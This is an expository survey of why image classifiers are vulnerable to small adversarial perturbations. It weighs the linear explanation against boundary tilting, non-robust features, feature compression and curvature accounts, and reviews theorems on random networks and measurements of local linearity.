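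Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change computed against one model also fools another with a different design or different training data. If the models were highly nonlinear, there would be no reason to expect them to fail on the same inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. Learning algorithms that generalise arrive at similar weights from different samples, so a change that aligns with one model's weights also aligns with the others'.

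To test this, they made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network on MNIST, kept the ones it misclassified, and ran a softmax classifier on them. The softmax classifier gave the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, or 84.6% of the time when counting only the examples both models got wrong. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the examples, well below its 99.9% error rate when FGSM uses its own gradient. The same calculation gives about 29% for the strongly nonlinear RBF network.

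Adversarial examples transfer much better between near-identical models. When Goodfellow and colleagues designed examples against one of the twelve maxout networks, the whole group had an error rate of 87.9%, almost as high as when they designed examples against all twelve.

The 84.6% agreement is good evidence that a deep network and a linear one share harmful directions, but weaker evidence that linearity is the reason. Some agreement would arise anyway because some digits look alike, so a distorted 4 is more likely to be mistaken for a 9 than for a 0. Two models can also share a direction because both learned the same pattern in the data, however nonlinear they are elsewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that a significant proportion of the shared mistakes is consistent with linear behaviour.

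### Existing and being easy to find

The linear explanation addresses both why adversarial examples exist and why attackers can find them with so little computation, but it explains the second much better.

An adversarial example can exist even when the gradient doesn't help an attacker find it. Suppose a score is perfectly flat around an image but drops sharply a short distance away in one direction. The gradient at the image is zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow. The reverse happens in the small network with its weights divided by ten, where the attacker knows the best direction but moving in it changes the score too little for the attack to succeed.

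How vulnerable a linear score is depends heavily on its weights. For example, two linear scores might both have a margin of 2 on the same 224 × 224 image, with the attacker limited to a max-norm budget of 8/255. If the absolute weights sum to 50, the worst change lowers the margin by 50 × 8/255, or about 1.6, and the image keeps its label. If they sum to 500, the margin falls by about 15.7, far more than is needed to flip the label. The attacker can flip the label once the sum exceeds 63.75. Both scores are exactly linear, and if each has weights of equal size, the ratio of 388 between worst-case and random changes is the same for both.

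The vulnerable score would look harmless in ordinary testing. Its average absolute weight is 0.0033, and random noise of size 8/255 in every input typically changes the score by 0.04, a fiftieth of the margin.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) proves that some attack on a linear classifier succeeds if and only if the attack budget times the size of the weight vector reaches the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Any explanation of adversarial examples also has to show why trained networks meet the condition for a successful attack.

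Goodfellow and colleagues don't think deep networks are bound to be fooled by adversarial examples. A network with a hidden layer can keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still give different images different answers, which a linear model cannot do. Training a maxout network on FGSM examples cut its error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Whether more inputs make a classifier more vulnerable

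Goodfellow and colleagues base their explanation on the number of inputs, n. If the average weight m stays fixed, the largest shift εmn grows in proportion to n. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score w·x is also a sum of n products. If the score also grows in proportion to n, adding inputs doesn't increase the shift relative to the score.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, filling in the new pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an attack with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

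The result is sound, but interpolated pixels add no information beyond what their neighbours already contain. The products wᵢxᵢ then keep their pattern of signs, so the score grows with n, as does the attack's effect. Where the products largely cancel, the score grows only like √n, and the attack's effect relative to the score grows like √n. Vilucchio and colleagues analyse inputs of the second kind, with independent random entries and weights spread over all of them. As the number of inputs grows, the probability that an attack exists approaches one, even when the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited to a small fixed fraction of the input's norm. They note that classifiers with few nonzero weights can behave differently. Whether high dimension matters therefore depends on whether the extra inputs carry new information.

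Another argument from dimension doesn't need linearity. It uses concentration of measure, the fact that in many dimensions almost all of a space lies close to any region that isn't vanishingly small. Suppose that inputs follow a standard bell curve in each of 150,528 dimensions, so that a typical input has length 388, and that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs then lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65, which is about 1.2% of the length of a typical input. This holds whatever the shape of the error region.

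Photographs do not fill their space like random noise. If they did, anything with a small error rate would have adversarial examples nearly everywhere. Linearity would be the mildest case, because the theorem's bound is exact for an error region with a flat boundary, and a region of any other shape with the same probability lies at least as close to the rest of the space. The theorem would also apply to a human observer who made errors 1% of the time, so it can't explain why the changes that fool a network leave people unaffected. Concentration of measure is compatible with the linear account in a limited way, because it concerns only how near the errors are, and an attacker still has to find them.

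### What makes the gradient steep compared with the margin

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, knew of no fully accepted explanation, and Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, still describe the principles behind accuracy and robustness as "poorly understood". Several of the leading proposals include criticism of the linear explanation, but most of them can be read as answers to the question it leaves open, namely why the gradient is so steep compared with the margin.

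Tanay and Griffin's own explanation of adversarial examples is *boundary tilting*. Training images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's weight along a direction with little variation can take almost any value without changing its answers on real images. Suppose that one class centres on (1, 0) and the other on (−1, 0), and that the second coordinate is rarely more than 0.001 from zero. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ classify such data almost identically. An attacker starting at (1, 0) must move a distance of 1 to reach the boundary with the score x₁, but only needs to lower the second coordinate by 0.01 with x₁ + 100x₂.

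They measure the tilt against the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one average to the other. If another linear classifier's weight vector makes an angle θ with that line, and its boundary passes through the midpoint, then an attacker starting from a class average needs to move only cos θ times half the distance between the averages. In one of their examples, the data's standard deviation in the low-variance direction is a thousandth of that in the other direction. Increasing the tilt along the low-variance direction from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the nearest centroid classifier has no tilt in that direction, an attacker facing a classifier tilted by 81° needs to move only 16% as far as against the nearest centroid classifier.

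None of this conflicts with near-linearity. The whole derivation is for linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin say that their picture works with a flat boundary. They add a reason for weights to be large where large weights serve no purpose. As a remedy, they propose regularisation, which keeps weights small by adding penalties during training. With a strong enough penalty, their support vector machine became the nearest centroid classifier, while with a very weak one it overfitted the training data by tilting.

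The remedy has been hard to extend to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that generic regularisation, such as dropout and pretraining, did not significantly reduce vulnerability. When they penalised the absolute values of the weights in a maxout network's first layer, even a small penalty left the network with more than 5% error on its training data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training does remove the tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient, which is generally perpendicular to the boundary, would then point along the directions in which real images vary. This would explain why, in the same study, networks trained against stronger attacks have adversarial examples closer to the set of natural images.

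Ilyas and co-authors attributed adversarial examples to the data, according to the summary in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021). They argued that images contain *non-robust features*, patterns that networks use because they predict the label well, but that lose their predictive value when an attacker changes the image slightly. They extracted robust and non-robust features from training images, and removing the non-robust ones made classifiers less vulnerable but also less accurate.

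A linear classifier can combine weak evidence from many inputs into an accurate prediction that small changes to those inputs can reverse. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 inputs equals 0.02y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One input alone predicts the label barely better than chance. The sum of all the inputs averages 200y with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.04 against the label, a twenty-fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the sum averages −200y and the classifier is right only 2.3% of the time. No other classifier would do better on the original data, so the weakness doesn't come from poor training. The dot-product argument of 2014 explains this failure in terms of the classifier's weights, while the non-robust features account explains the same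 failure in terms of what the weights respond to. Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks trained on the same images can learn the same features.

The main reply is that data cannot be the whole cause. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point to later experiments in which networks trained on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. They also dispute that non-robust features are a separate kind of feature. They argue that a non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one, in which case deleting it from the data would be a mistake.

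Gao and colleagues argue that a network responds to a compressed version of what separates two classes. In their constructed data, each input is x = Az, where A is a random d × d matrix and z has d entries, each +1 or −1. The class is the last entry of z. Flipping only that entry adds or subtracts twice the last column of A, whose length is about √d. A linear network that outputs exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other must ignore every other column, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to d − 1 random vectors. That leaves a single direction, and the last column's component along it is typically only about 1 in size, however large d is. An attacker needs to cancel only that component. A classifier that compares the input with every possible x and picks the nearest would withstand changes that grow like √d.

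This leads to their objection to the linear explanation, and the two linear scores support that objection. Almost every classifier, including the nearest-point classifier in their example, is more robust to random noise than to the worst change of the same size. The gap is a factor of about √d for both the network and the nearest-point classifier, so it can't be what makes the network fragile.

Their measurements agree fairly well with the theory but cover few cases. With d = 12, they trained linear networks 50 times, and 18 runs classified the training data perfectly and came close to the weights that the theory assumes. In those runs, an attacker needed on average 0.36 of the change that would defeat the nearest-point classifier, and the theory predicted 0.33. On ImageNet, they used four photographs of English springer spaniels and a standard network. Making the network classify these as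 Afghan hounds took a change of 6% to 8% of half the distance to the closest Afghan hound photograph, and the theory predicted 3% to 8%. Nobody knows what an optimal classifier would do with photographs, and the halfway point between two pictures of dogs is a rough approximation of it. A short 2026 version of the work, by Gao, Lu and colleagues, has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

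Compression is closer to the linear account, and to boundary tilting, than the dispute suggests. Gao and colleagues measure it by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line to the nearest input of another class, whereas Tanay and Griffin use the angle to the line between class averages. In both cases, a larger angle reduces the distance the attacker must move. To predict that distance on ImageNet, Gao and colleagues also assume local linearity, meaning that the gradient stays about the same along the attacker's short path.

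### When the changed image really belongs to another class

An input changed enough to meet the condition on budget, weights and margin may no longer deserve its old label, as an example from Tanay and Griffin shows. Their images measure 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. The absolute weights sum to about 5,000, ten times as much as in the vulnerable score above, but the margin is about 2,500, so an attacker has to move every pixel on the right by 0.5. This turns that half grey, and a person would also hesitate over how to label the image.

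They suspect that something similar happens in the experiment with 3s and 7s. The weights that logistic regression learns look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, so the attack partly erases one digit and draws the other. Goodfellow and colleagues had judged that people would not readily connect the same pattern with either digit, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile by eye. But the changes to the digits are plainly visible, unlike the change to the panda, and the pattern added to the panda looks like noise to people. The ease of fooling a linear model on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about what happens in a deep network on photographs.

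Vilucchio and colleagues make the distinction exact for linear classifiers. They assume that a true weight vector w* determines the right answer, and they call an attack *consistent* if it flips the model's answer while leaving the true score w*·x unchanged. A consistent attack can therefore only move the input at right angles to w*, so only the part of the model's weight vector perpendicular to w* helps the attacker. If the two vectors are 30° apart, a consistent attack must move the input twice as far, in Euclidean distance, as an unrestricted one, because sin 30° is one half. If they point the same way, as in the classifier for black and white half-images, no consistent attack exists, however large the weights are.

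This theory refines the linear account. It also gives a second reason, besides steepness, why linear models are vulnerable. Training on limited data never recovers w* exactly, and in high dimensions an attacker can easily exploit a small error in direction.

### An account based on curvature

Barati and colleagues return to the idea that the function bends too much between the training points. They argue that as training data accumulate, a learned classifier can approach the right answer at every point but at different rates, so that large errors survive in small regions. They illustrate this with a polynomial classifier that has to separate two points, 0 and 1. A classifier built from Bernstein polynomials switches cleanly between the classes once, while one built from Chebyshev polynomials gets both training points right but oscillates between them. As the degree of the Chebyshev polynomials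 rises, the wrongly labelled stretches become more finely mixed with the right ones.

This cause is incompatible with near-linearity, since a function that oscillates within the attacker's budget is not locally linear there. It is the kind of mechanism that Szegedy and colleagues left out, and it produces something like the pockets they described. But Barati and colleagues concede that it doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs.

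## What has been proved about single gradient steps

For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved both claims that the linear explanation needs. The gradient is large compared with the output, and it predicts changes in the output well over the distance the attacker has to move. Networks have random weights before training, so their answers can't yet be judged right or wrong. The theorems therefore treat the sign of the output as the network's answer and concern how small a change to the input reverses it.

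### The argument for a random two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x)

where the sum runs over k hidden units and ψ is the activation function. The input x has d entries and length √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The entries of each weight vector wᵢ come from a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1/d, which makes wᵢ about 1 long. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

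The output is of order 1, meaning its typical size does not depend on d. Each unit's input wᵢ·x follows a standard normal distribution. A sum of k terms with random signs grows like √k, and the factor 1/√k cancels that growth. For ReLU units, the root-mean-square output is √(1/2), or about 0.71.

The gradient's length is also of order 1. The gradient is (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ψ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ, and for ReLU the slope ψ′ is 1 for the active half of the units and 0 for the rest. The sum of k/2 vectors of length 1 that point in unrelated directions has length about √(k/2), and multiplying by 1/√k gives a gradient of length about 0.71.

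The gradient also changes little over a short step. If the attacker adds a vector δ of length 1 to x, each unit's input changes by about 1/√d, so a ReLU switches on or off only if its input was within about that distance of zero. With d = 10,000 and a fixed δ perpendicular to x, about 0.3% of the units switch. This changes the gradient by about 0.06, or 8% of its length.

The tangent at x therefore predicts that the sign flips at a distance of |f| divided by the gradient's length, which is typically about 1. With d = 10,000 the input has length 100, so this distance is about 1% of the input's length, or a change of 0.01 in a typical entry. The output follows a bell curve across random networks, so the tangent predicts that a step of length 2 will flip the sign in about 95% of them. A step of length 1 in a random direction would typically change the output by only 0.007.

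A small step is enough because x is almost perpendicular to the gradient, as random directions in 10,000 dimensions usually are. For a ReLU network without bias terms, f(x) equals the dot product of x with the gradient at x, which would be about 71 if the two pointed the same way. Only about 1 of the input's 100 units of length lies along the gradient, so the attacker has to cancel only that unit.

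The 8% estimate assumed a fixed δ, but the attacker's δ depends on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient for all δ up to a given length simultaneously. They then choose a step that, according to the tangent, should change the output by at least ten times its current value, and show that the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its minimum length along that step. The tangent's error is then too small to keep the output from changing sign.

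### From shrinking layers to any width

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first result of this type, for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The weight matrices in such a network keep the gradient from vanishing even when many units are inactive. The proof shows that the gradient stays large everywhere near x but not that it keeps its direction, so the attacker may need many small steps.

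Unlike the argument from concentration of measure, this result holds for any distribution of inputs, including ones that some other classifier could handle robustly.

Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step is enough in networks with one hidden layer, without requiring the layers to shrink. With ReLU, their theorem requires a width k of at least about d·log²(d) and less than about exp(d^0.24), with unspecified constants. If the constants are all 1, then at d = 10,000 the width would have to be at least about 850,000 and less than about 9,000, which is impossible. The ReLU theorem describes what happens as d grows very large, so it may not cover the worked example. The conditions are much milder for smooth activation functions.

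Their experiments are more informative about networks of ordinary size. In networks with one hidden layer and with d and k above 50, a gradient step flipped the output's sign in every case. But if the units were ReLUs, the search allowed steps up to about 14 long, while the input at d = 50 is only 7 long. The average step needed is better evidence, since it stayed roughly constant as d and k grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly.

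Bubeck and colleagues also point out that an attacker could use one direction, Σ aᵢwᵢ, for every input, changing only the sign of the step. In a ReLU network this direction is about 45° from the gradient at any given input, so the attacker has to move about 1.4 times as far as when following the gradient.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the single-step result to any fixed number of layers. It shows that such a network is close to a random linear function in a large ball around the input. The proof works through the network's narrowest layers, because the image of a ball of inputs has its lowest dimension there. The result is even further from covering networks of practical size. With one hidden layer and a widest layer of 10,000 units, the theorem requires the narrowest layer to have about 10²³¹ units if the unspecified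 constant is 1.

They also prove that this result requires a limit on depth. If the number of layers grows as a large enough power of d, the network computes an almost constant function, and no small change to the input flips the sign of its output. This fits the collapse of very deep ReLU networks that Martens and colleagues described.

### Linearity along one direction

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) contains the result that matters most for the linear explanation. It removes the upper limit on width, which Bubeck and colleagues had left as an open problem, and allows almost any continuous activation function whose slope grows no faster than a power of its input. Its theorems cover networks with one or more hidden layers. The most general result shows that the probability of a successful attack approaches one as d and the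 width grow, but does not give the rate.

The earlier single-step proofs showed that the gradient is nearly constant in every direction around x. Montanari and Wu show only that the function is nearly linear along the gradient. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. But the gradient depends on the first weight matrix W only through a few products, such as Wx. Once those are fixed, the rest of W is still random, so Montanari and Wu can work out the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step.

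The attacker needs only this weaker property. For example, the function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10·cos(1000x₂) has gradient (1, 0) at any point where x₂ = 0, and it is exactly linear along that direction. But changing x₂ by 0.00314 lowers g by 20. Qin and colleagues' worst-case measure of linearisation error, γ, would therefore be large, even though the tangent gives the exact effect of this gradient step. A large γ therefore does not show that a single gradient step will fail.

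The theorem also shows that near-linearity in random networks doesn't come simply from gently curved activation functions, and Montanari and Wu say it is "not a naive consequence of the smoothness of the activation functions". Their theorem covers units that compute z², for instance. In the two-layer network above, such units give a typical output of 1.73 and a gradient of length about 2, so the tangent predicts a typical step of 0.87, slightly less than for ReLU. With d = 10,000, the step changes each unit's input by only about 0.01, and z² is almost straight over so short an interval. The near-linearity here comes from the large number of inputs, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed it to the choice of nearly linear units.

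This seems to conflict with the partial resistance of the 2014 RBF network, but a remark by Montanari and Wu suggests why the two cases differ. If each unit returns zero until its input exceeds 1, and x is much shorter than √d, then practically every unit's input stays far below 1, so the gradient vanishes and a small step changes nothing. RBF units also respond little to inputs far from their centres. Whether curvature protects a network depends on where the units' inputs lie, and the standard random scaling places them where the units respond.

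### Convolutional networks and the steepest slope

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so the entries of a layer's full matrix are no longer independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width. The proof uses a geometric inequality about rotations in high dimensions and does not give a way to find the examples.

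In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that a single gradient step, with a length of order ‖x‖/√d for typical inputs, flips the sign of a convolutional network's output with probability at least 0.95. No attack can succeed with a much shorter step in general, because flipping the sign of a random linear function takes a step of that order. They split each layer's input into spatial frequencies, which a convolution processes separately, and so reduce one large structured matrix to many small ones. Their theorem requires a constant number of layers, widths that do not increase too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. The last requirement excludes ReLU, though they conjecture that similar ideas would cover it.

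All these proofs concern the slope at a given input. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, compute how steep a random ReLU network can be at any input, including under the max norm. For wide networks without bias terms, the steepest slope is at most about √(1 + ln L) times the slope at a typical input, where L is the number of hidden layers. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2.4 times for 100 layers, so a typical input is almost as exposed as the worst one.

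### Training that stays close to the starting weights

The simplest way to extend these results to trained networks is to assume that training hardly moves the weights. This is called *lazy training*, a standard setting for proofs that very wide networks can learn. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) considers ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units and output weights fixed at +1 or −1. Inputs have length 1, and each unit starts with a random weight vector of length about √d. Each vector may then move by at most C/√m, where C is a constant.

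Such small movements can change the output by up to C, which can be enough to fit the training labels, but they cannot make the gradient small. With d = 10,000, the gradient's length starts at about 71, and Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no permitted movement brings it below 25. A single gradient step of order 1/√d therefore still flips the output's sign. This holds for every training method that stays within the limit, including adversarial training.

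In tests of this result on handwritten 0s and 1s, at sizes from 25 to 784 pixels, the networks misclassified fewer than 1% of test digits, and the smallest successful step shrank roughly like 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. If the theorem's constants were 1, it would require at least about 9 million units and at most 141 at 784 pixels, which is impossible. The results for the tested networks, which had 1,000 to 100,000 units, are therefore evidence beyond what the theorem guarantees.

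In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks adversarially and varied how far the weights could move from their random starting values. With full-size digits and a Euclidean budget of 0.2, a fifth of the input's length, networks whose weights stayed well within about 25/√m of the start had no robust accuracy. Networks whose weights could move slightly further became completely robust to an attack that takes repeated gradient steps. The vulnerability here comes from keeping the weights close to their starting values, and letting them move further can remove it, at least on this easy task.

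### What longer training converges to

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow until the loss approaches zero, with no limit on how far the weights move. Many networks fit the training data equally well, and training's tendency to reach particular ones is called its *implicit bias*. Here, training tends towards networks that satisfy certain optimality conditions for keeping the weights small while giving every training example an output of the right sign and of size at least 1.

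An example from Vardi and colleagues shows that small weights can make a network easier to attack. It has d = 10,000 training inputs, where input i is 100 in position i and zero elsewhere. Half the labels are +1 and half are −1. One network has a unit for each input, with an added constant of −1 that keeps the unit off for all other inputs. Changing its answer on any training input takes a step of at least 50. A second network halves the weights and drops the constants. It gives the same outputs on the training data, but a step of length 2.83 turns an output of +1 into −1.

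This attack doesn't depend on local linearity, because a gradient step can succeed even where the tangent is a poor approximation. At each training input, the other 9,999 units of the second network are exactly at the point where they switch on. If we take ReLU's slope there to be zero, the gradient has length 0.01, and the tangent predicts that the attacker must move a distance of 100 to bring the output to zero. After a tiny random nudge, about half of those units are on. A single gradient step of length 2.83, twice what the new tangent predicts, then brings the output to zero.

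The general theorem assumes that the training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and that neither class is too rare. It also limits the number of training examples, to roughly √d if the inputs are random. With m examples, a single perturbation of length about √(d/m) flips the answer on every training input when it is added to inputs in one class and subtracted from inputs in the other. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it transfers to any network of this type that gradient flow could reach.

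Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with random inputs and random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples for d between 100 and 1,000. One small perturbation still flipped the classification of every example near the minimum margin, and those examples made up at least 92% of the data. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in ordinary practice, and with random labels there is no pattern to generalise. The theorem concerns robustness only on training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), by Frei and co-authors, considers generalisation and robustness together in ReLU networks.

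Melamed and co-authors have studied training data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace, where the reasoning for random networks still partly applies after training. Each gradient update to a first-layer unit adds a multiple of a training input to its weights, so training neither changes nor depends on the part of the weights perpendicular to the data's subspace. Suppose that d = 10,000, the data span 100 dimensions, and the two-layer network above starts from its random weights and keeps its output weights fixed. If half the units are active after training, the gradient still has a component of length about 0.70 perpendicular to the subspace. If training has raised the output to 5, the tangent predicts that a step of length about 7 in that direction flips the output's sign, while the input itself has length 100.

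This calculation holds only for plain gradient descent, because a penalty on large weights would gradually shrink the unused part. It also helps explain the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin describe, since such training does not remove weight from directions in which the data do not vary.

None of these theorems covers a deep network trained on real data. The proofs for random networks require the weights to be independent of one another, but training makes them depend on the data and on each other. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. The theorems also assume a fixed activation function between matrices, which excludes attention and therefore transformers.

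The evidence for trained deep networks has to come from experiments. Daniely and Schacham ran a small initial one, training networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They scaled each image, as a vector, to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away.

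## How well the linear approximation holds around an input

Researchers can measure near-linearity in a trained network by counting the linear pieces between two inputs, measuring the error of the tangent approximation, comparing gradients at nearby points, or measuring curvature. The same network can look nearly linear by one measure and strongly nonlinear by another. The best-known result against the linear explanation relies on counting pieces and comparing gradients, but the success of a gradient step depends on the tangent approximation's error in the direction of the attack.

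### Four measures on one line

The small network with two hidden units shows how the measures come apart. Along the straight line from (1, 1) to (3, −4), its output f falls from 4 to −3:

| Part of the line | Active units | Gradient | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | h1 | (2, 2) | −3 |
| Next sixth | h1 and h2 | (−1, 2) | −2 |
| Last third | h2 | (−3, 0) | −2 |

The line crosses three pieces. This count shows how often a ReLU switches on or off, but a switch that barely changes the slope counts as much as one that reverses it.

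The tangent at (1, 1) predicts a fall of 6 by the end of the line, but the real fall is 7. The linearisation error there is 1, or 14% of the real change.

The gradient changes much more. In the middle piece it differs from the starting gradient by 106% of the starting gradient's length, and in the last piece by 190%. The average difference over the line, weighted by the length of each piece, is 81%. The tangent still approximates f fairly well because the difference in the last piece, (−5, −2), is at right angles to the line and so has no effect on f along it.

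Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes with distance. For a smooth function, it comes from the second derivatives. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear piece and a sharp kink at each boundary, so we have to measure its curvature by comparing gradients a chosen distance apart. If we move right from (1, 1), the gradient is the same after a distance of 0.5, but after a distance of 2 its first entry has fallen by 3, an average of 1.5 per unit. A curvature figure for a ReLU network therefore means little without the distance used to measure it.

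How much error an attacker can tolerate depends on the margin. If the tangent misjudges the fall in the margin by at most δ, the attack is certain to succeed when the predicted fall exceeds the margin plus δ. The earlier linear score, whose absolute weights sum to 500, has a margin of 2, and the worst change within a budget of 8/255 lowers the margin by 15.7. If a curved function had the same margin and tangent, the attack would still succeed even if the tangent overestimated the fall by 13, more than 80% of the prediction.

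How linear a classifier appears also depends on which output one measures. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and the size of its slope with respect to m is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.5 at the decision boundary. So even in logistic regression, where the margin is exactly affine and FGSM is exact, the loss gradient becomes 75 times as long between a margin of 5 and the boundary, though its direction stays the same. Comparing the lengths of loss gradients would therefore show large changes even in a linear classifier.

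### Cutting a line into its exact pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, ExactLine, follows a line segment through the network one layer at a time. An affine layer keeps the segment straight. At a ReLU layer, each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the segment, so it can cross zero at most once. If it crosses while going from q to r, it does so at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. In the small network, x1 + x2 goes from 2 to −1 and crosses zero at 2/3, while x1 − 2 goes from −1 to 1 and crosses at 1/2. Sorting these crossings gives the three pieces in the table. Each piece leaves the layer as a straight segment, and ExactLine repeats the procedure on each one at the next layer.

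Restricting the problem to a line makes an exact answer practical to compute. For a fixed number of layers, the running time grows at most polynomially with the number of units, whereas exact methods that cover the whole input space can take exponential time. Most units never switch along a given line, and the method often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Large ImageNet networks took over an hour because of their max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small window.

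Dividing a line of inputs exactly into the pieces where the network is linear can also reveal behavior that sampling misses. In a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a "weak left" region. A plot based on sampled points had missed it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested whether an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear piece of the network. They took pairs that the network classified differently, divided the line from each image to its FGSM version into segments on which the network is linear, and found that the line crossed many pieces.

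Sotoudeh and Thakur then compared the FGSM line with one of the same length in a random direction, using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ordinarily trained networks on one of these datasets, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as the random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so in about a quarter of cases the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random one. They concluded that adversarial examples are associated with "unusually non-linear" directions.

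The 36% higher count of pieces along the FGSM direction is weaker evidence than it sounds. A ReLU switches when its input reaches zero, so a change that moves hidden units further should switch more of them. The FGSM direction is designed to move the output much further than random noise would, up to 28 times as far for a linear score on an MNIST digit. The increase in pieces is small by comparison, so relative to how far the output moves, the FGSM direction may well cross fewer pieces than a random one.

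The average difference of more than 250% between gradients comes from their second test, which accounts for the possibility that separate pieces have similar slopes. They compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in every piece along the FGSM line, weighting each piece by its length. They concluded from this that the tangent is not a particularly good approximation in these regions and that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

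Sotoudeh and Thakur's gradient comparison is the better of their two tests, and it is evidence against the claim that the network is nearly affine around an image, because the difference would be close to zero if the gradient barely changed. But it doesn't show how inaccurately the tangent predicted the output. If every later gradient equaled the starting gradient plus a vector 2.5 times as long, at right angles to the attack, the difference would be 250%, yet the tangent would predict the effect of the attack exactly. If every later gradient were instead −1.5 times the starting one, the difference would also be 250%, but the output would move in the opposite direction from the prediction. A complete reversal like this cannot have been typical, because they used only pairs in which the FGSM image received a different label.

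The 250% figure could also be large because of how it was measured. A relative difference grows without limit as the starting gradient approaches zero, so a few images with very small starting gradients can dominate an average. Sotoudeh and Thakur also describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, the gradient of the loss. If they compared loss gradients throughout, some of the 250% comes from softmax and would appear even in a linear classifier.

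### Measurements that look more linear

The 2014 plot of logits along the FGSM direction suggests the opposite. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the curves as "conspicuously piecewise linear", with a few long, straight stretches. The plot covers one image, one maxout network and one direction. It also can't show small kinks. The logit at any point adds up all the slopes before it, so small changes of slope in opposite directions cancel, and a line made of thousands of short pieces can look straight. The plot also leaves out every change in the gradient at right angles to the FGSM direction, which the 250% figure includes.

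Another experiment in the same paper tested single gradient steps far from any training image. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one step along the gradient of a chosen class's probability, using a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Averaged over the ten classes, the network classified the result as the chosen class 75.3% of the time. This average overstates the effect of the step, because the network already classified many of the noise images as frogs, and frogs were among the easiest targets. Airplanes are a stricter test because the network classified none of the original noise images as airplanes. For that class, one step succeeded 24.7% of the time.

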